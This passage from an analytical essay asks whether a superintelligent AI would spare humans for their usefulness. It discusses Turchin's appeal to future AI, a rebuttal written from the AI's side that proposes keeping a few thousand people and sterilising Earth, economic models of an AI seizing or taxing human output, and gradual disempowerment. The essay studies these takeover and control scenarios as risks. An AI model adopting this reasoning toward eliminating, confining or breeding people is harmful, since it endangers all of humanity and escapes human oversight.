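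But waiting also has irreversible effects. Galaxies move permanently out of reach, and people who are still free might build a rival AI. The option to use humans later also loses value as the AI learns. Once it has found a better alternative to humans for every plausible use, it has no reason left to wait. It could also keep much of the option without keeping anyone alive. Turchin himself asks an AI that must kill humanity to do it reversibly, by freezing or scanning people's brains first, and estimates that information about humanity would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material.

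He also argues that if an AI killed people to protect itself, it would do so either too early, while it still needs them to keep the electricity running, or too late, once it lives in something like a cloud of microscopic robots in the ocean and people can no longer hurt it. He thinks the period in between would be very short or wouldn't exist.

If AI becomes self-sufficient through ordinary robots, though, that period could last for years. Its first factories would be few and easy to bomb. Turchin's argument is much stronger for an AI that goes straight from relying on human-run power stations to having bodies that nobody can destroy.

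He is less convincing about people as long-term workers. He suggests that they could sort rubbish, since bodies repair and reproduce themselves, but admits that microscopic machines could do it more efficiently. He writes that people might later survive only because killing them would take more effort than their atoms were worth. Elsewhere he says it is "safe to say" that humans are worth 1% of all the resources available to an AI. He gives no calculation for this figure, which is a billion times his estimate of the resources needed to preserve them.

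In 2023 four writers who drew on Turchin's letter published their own appeal to a future superintelligence. They repeated the argument about keeping options open, and added that an AI that seized human property might lose the trust of other AIs. They wrote that most people would happily go on producing training data. If that wasn't enough, they offered to have humanity build machines to look for other ways to be useful, and asked for a few centuries to try.

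The AI might give up very little by granting those centuries, but the offer depends on people finding a use for themselves that a superintelligence had missed. The request for time is more persuasive to an AI that would slightly prefer people to live and only needs an excuse to spare them.

Another writer answered the appeal point by point, taking the AI's side. He accepted that a future use for humans was a good reason to keep some, but not billions. He argued that preserving three-toed sloths doesn't require a billion of them, and that a few thousand humans in a space habitat would do just as well. He added that the AI could switch off their life support if they caused trouble, and would do best to sterilise Earth so that nobody there could threaten it.

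Estimates of what an AI would give up to spare humans support this grim rebuttal if the main loss is delay, because an AI could shelter a few thousand people much faster than eight billion. Arguments based on trust answer the rebuttal better, since a trading partner that judged an AI by how it had treated its creators would presumably notice that it had killed nearly all of them. Real concern for each person would also protect everyone, but it doesn't depend on anyone being useful.

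### When usefulness could tip the balance

Sparing people would take few resources, so $U$ and $D$ are small, but that doesn't make human work or data any more valuable to an indifferent AI. Such an AI would close the gap if a square metre of solar panel there gained it more than humanity supplies per square metre of sunlight.

The comparison changes if the AI has some other reason to spare people, such as slight concern or a possible reward. Let $w$ be what that reason is worth to it. As before, $V$ is the value of what people supply and $S$ is the cost of the cheapest substitute. The AI keeps people if

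$$w+\min(V,S)>U+D$$

Suppose the upkeep and danger of humans come to 100 units, and the AI's slight concern for them is worth 70. If people also do work that would take 40 units to replace, the total value of keeping them is 110 and they survive. If a new machine can do that work for 20, the total falls to 90 and they don't. An AI with no concern for them would get rid of them in both cases.

Human usefulness changes the outcome only if an AI's other reasons for sparing people are almost enough on their own. An AI willing to devote a billionth of a galaxy's resources to people would keep them even if they were useless, but a little usefulness wouldn't be enough to make an indifferent AI keep them.

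Human usefulness could matter most in the early years, when an AI has only Earth's resources, sparing people takes a noticeable share of them, and it most needs miners and technicians. If the AI cares slightly about people, their work might keep them alive until sparing them takes almost none of its resources. If it doesn't care about them, their work would only delay its decision about whether to spare them.

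## How humans might live if kept for their usefulness

An AI that kept people for their work or data would probably also control how they lived. Premise 6 of the usefulness argument is that these people would live tolerably. The closest evidence is how animals live when people keep them for their usefulness.

### How useful animals live

Chickens are extremely numerous because they are useful to humans. People slaughtered 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, most of them chickens, and the yearly total had been rising for 60 years, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

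Most farm animals live in poor conditions. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 74% of the world's land livestock, about 23 billion animals at any one time, are on factory farms. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on assumptions from a source that doesn't clearly explain its methods. In the United States, where the data are better, the share is about 99%. A chicken can live for many years, but most on factory farms die within two months. Farmers typically take calves from their mothers shortly after birth, and commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*.

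Few farmers do this out of cruelty. Comfort costs money, and farmers who compete on price tend to provide it only when it pays. An indifferent AI would make the same calculation about people. Suppose a worker in a bare dormitory uses 10 units of upkeep and produces 50, while a worker in a comfortable home uses 30 and produces 60. The AI gains 40 from the first worker and 30 from the second, so it would choose the dormitory even though the comfortable worker produces more.

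Treatment also depends on what the keeper wants. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity* points out that people value sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns, which does not help the animals. Animals on game farms may have a fairly easy life on open land, because hunters want to find them there. A shepherd needs a dog's judgement, and so has good reason to keep the dog healthy. An AI that needed human judgement might treat people more like sheepdogs than like chickens, but a shepherd still decides whether the dog breeds and what happens to it when it can no longer work.

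Affection protects some animals, including many of the horses that survived the arrival of engines, but it may not last if something more lovable comes along. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that the number of horses would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more loving.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI* also suggests that an AI might treat people well in the hope that its more powerful successors would treat it well. People who expect to build a superintelligence already have the same reason to be kind to chickens, but that reason has changed farming very little.

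### Bargaining with a keeper

Unlike chickens, people can go on strike, bargain and plan an escape. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even an AI that gave no weight to human welfare might therefore leave people a good share of what they produced.

In one version of Thompson's model, a single AI is so strong that nobody can punish it or get away from it. It can seize everything people make. This gains it $S$ in the first year but only $s$ in each later year, because people who expect to lose everything produce less. Or it can tax them and gain a moderate amount $T$ every year. If the AI counts each year's income at a fraction $\delta$ of the previous year's, it does better by taxing when

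$$\frac{T}{1-\delta}\ge S+\frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Suppose seizing everything brings in 100 at first and 10 a year after that, while taxing brings in 40 a year. With a discount factor of $\delta=0.9$, seizing is worth 190 and taxing is worth 400. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan. By the same logic, an AI that enslaved people would give them food, health care and education if these raised their output enough, and would avoid torture that lowered their output.

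The model leaves out the option of replacing people. Suppose the AI could remove them, earn nothing for a year while it built machines on their land, and then earn 60 a year, which would be worth 540 in total. In this example, patience stops the AI from plundering people but also makes it willing to wait for their replacements. Thompson suggests that people might pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it did them, but they would need to have something it wanted.

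Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take what people have. People could then produce just enough for themselves until the AI paid them in advance for more, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. But he treats humanity as a single player. A real strike would need billions of people to hold out together, and the AI could reward a few for working and threaten the rest. People would be better off if several AIs competed for them, because they could move to whichever took the least. This would work only if the AIs let them leave and didn't agree to take the same amount.

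### Whether forced work is bad work

Supporters of premise 6 can also cite the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea, who argued in 1984 that threats can get hard physical effort out of people but work poorly for tasks that need care, where a resentful worker can do expensive damage. If an AI wanted people for delicate repairs, it might do better to pay them and treat them decently.

The argument is weaker for workers who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. An AI could watch their every movement, so careless work would be much harder to hide. Threats have produced skilled work too. The Soviet Union imprisoned the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and many of his colleagues, who designed a successful bomber, the Tu-2, while imprisoned. They ate and slept better than prisoners in ordinary labour camps because the state needed their skills, but it still kept them locked up.

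An AI would probably have more reason to give people freedom if it kept them for their data than if it kept them for their work. Frightened people tend to say what they think the questioner wants to hear, and captive people can't show how they would run a city. An AI that wanted to know what free people choose would have to let some people choose. This is the best reason to expect a useful population to have some freedom, but it applies only to an AI that wants this kind of data, and even that AI might only need people to believe they were free.

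An AI that chose which humans had children could slowly breed out the traits that make people hard to keep, as farmers have bred animals for tameness for thousands of years. After enough generations, people might never think of going on strike.

### Four arrangements

How people lived would depend a great deal on the arrangement under which they survived.

| Arrangement | How many people live | Who decides how they live | What ends it |
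|---|---|---|---|
| A sample kept for study | Perhaps thousands, or more if the AI wants many separate societies | The AI, including who has children | The AI has learned enough, or can simulate people well enough |
| A workforce directed by AI | Thousands to tens of millions, by Cotra's and Lee's guesses | The AI, though workers with rare skills might bargain | Machines do the work for less than the workers' upkeep |
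| A population living on property it still owns | Possibly everyone, if enough people own something | The owners, within the law | Owners can't enforce their rights, or can't afford what they need |
| A partnership in which humans and AI need each other | Possibly billions | Whichever partner controls reproduction and the flow of information | Either partner learns to do without the other |

If an AI kept people only as a sample or a workforce, most of humanity might die even if the survivors lived well. People with property could be numerous and free without being useful to anyone, but they would need courts and police that still protected them. A partnership sounds safest, because the AI would also be worse off if people disappeared.

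### Humans and AI as one organism

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. Natural selection would then act on the combination as a unit, much as it acts on an animal as well as on its cells. Something similar happened when two ancient microbes merged to form the type of complex cell that makes up all animals and plants.

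Natural selection could act on combinations of humans and AI only if they met Lewontin's conditions, so each combination would need to reproduce as a unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple way for this to happen. Each child would receive an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Children would then inherit their AI as well as their genes, and families with a successful combination would leave more descendants.

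In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) adds that AI systems might instead reproduce on their own and form partnerships with people, as separate species do in symbiosis. The partners could still have conflicting interests, so each would need ways to punish or leave a partner that cheated. A central AI that never reproduced could also change human evolution, for example if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular system.

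Control over reproduction matters because the partners in a merger can end up unequal. In the ancient merger, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Most of its genes have since moved to the nucleus or disappeared. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left and can't live outside a cell. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI wouldn't protect them.

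In his example, this might begin with an ordinary business. Companies compete, but they don't usually produce copies of themselves. If a company stored its routines, training and decision-making in an AI system, someone could copy the system to start a similar company with new staff. Without anyone having to plan it, competition would then favour the systems that spread most reliably, and companies would tend to hire and keep people who complied with those systems.

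Rainey calls his analysis speculative. Selection among families would be very slow because a human generation takes about 25 years. Ten generations would take 250 years, and AI might be able to do without people long before then. Selection among businesses could be much faster.

A partnership can end even after well over a billion years if one partner gains a substitute for the other. In 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, had lost its mitochondria completely. Its ancestors had acquired bacterial genes that did the last essential job they needed mitochondria for. Premise 2 would fail for people in the same way if AI gained a substitute for what they provide.

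### Why powerful people need everyone else

People's usefulness also protects them today, because governments and companies need them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can help to remove a government by voting or rebelling.

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and collects an extra $400,000 in tax over the child's working life. If AI later does the work and the former pupil earns nothing, the government loses its financial reason to fund that education. Parents may still want human teachers, but they won't get them if neither they nor the government will pay. Companies would also have less reason to pay good wages, and those that sell to ordinary people would lose customers. The remaining businesses could trade mostly with one another and with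 the state.

Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than countries with varied economies. A ruler who gets money from oil or minerals has less need of productive citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If taxes on AI companies came to dominate government revenue in the same way, the curse would have begun.

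Resource money doesn't always lead to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Research that Drago and Laine cite attributes such differences partly to the threat of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to share the money.

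They doubt that this threat would work against a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect plots early and use armed drones to put down an uprising. They also cite research on earlier weapons. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who had bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power became more widely spread. Drones could concentrate power again if a few people controlled them.

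### How people could lose influence gradually

Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful people who stop needing others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole, including its leaders, could lose influence. People steer institutions deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but institutions also serve people because they can't run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

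| Part of society | How needing people protects them | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers earn money, so companies make what they want to buy | Income goes to the owners of AI, or to AI systems themselves |
| Culture | Ideas that destroy their followers tend to die out with them | AI systems can keep such ideas going without human followers |
| Taxation | Governments gain from healthy, educated citizens | Governments live on taxes from AI companies |
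| Police and army | Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders | Machines do the watching and fighting |
| Law | Human officials and judges can use their discretion | AI writes and interprets laws too complex for people to follow |

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Both shares would probably fall if AI did most of the work. They could start falling before AI completely replaces anyone, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If one person with an AI can do the work of ten, a strike by the other nine would achieve little.

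Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live well on investments or public payments, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the more severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

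Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one part of society to repair another can move the problem elsewhere. People living on state payments would depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. This is a good reason to protect the political system as well as people's incomes, but not to reject the payments, since people with no income would have even less influence.

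Companies could also use profits from AI to lobby for weaker rules, which would help them earn more and lobby harder. A government that kept people in charge might fall behind a rival that didn't. These pressures make it hard for any one company or country to stop, even if its leaders can foresee the result.

### Whether votes and property can outlast economic need

People could lose their economic value without losing political power. As *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out, they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The retired people in Hanson's comparison keep their votes as well as their savings, and politicians compete for their support. But these retirees are a minority in a society that still depends on human work.

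Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. However, Norway still needs people to run its economy and army, and a country with advanced AI might not.

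Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would react. Their account includes many processes that worsen people's loss of influence, but few that counteract it. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. He also expects results to vary by place. For example, the European Union's employment protections might reduce the disruption, while China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI.

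He is right that a smooth, worldwide slide is unlikely, and the objection is a good reason to doubt any precise forecast. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had power because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people nobody needs would have much less effect, so resistance seems most likely to work early, while companies and governments still depend on the people resisting.

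People could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its user asked. A company might tell its AI to cut costs, and the AI might find a way to run the business without staff. An AI asked by a finance minister for the budget that will raise the most revenue might recommend building data centres instead of schools. An AI asked by a police chief to reduce riots might identify the organisers before they can meet. None of these systems would be seeking power or have any reason to remove anyone. But after thirty years of such decisions, citizens might have no work to withhold and no way to organise a protest.

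*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Depending on AI isn't enough by itself, since people often delegate decisions and can later take them back. By this standard, citizens who can still elect a government that controls the police and the data centres haven't permanently lost control, even if none of them has a job.

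People kept for their usefulness might find it hard to tell when they had lost political influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections continue, but representatives merely approve what AI systems recommend. Governments keep responding to visible emergencies while neglecting the slow loss of human influence. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates a real difficulty. If voters usually agreed with the recommendations, the results would look the same whether or not their votes still mattered. Voters would find out only when they voted for something that the AI systems, or the people who owned them, opposed.
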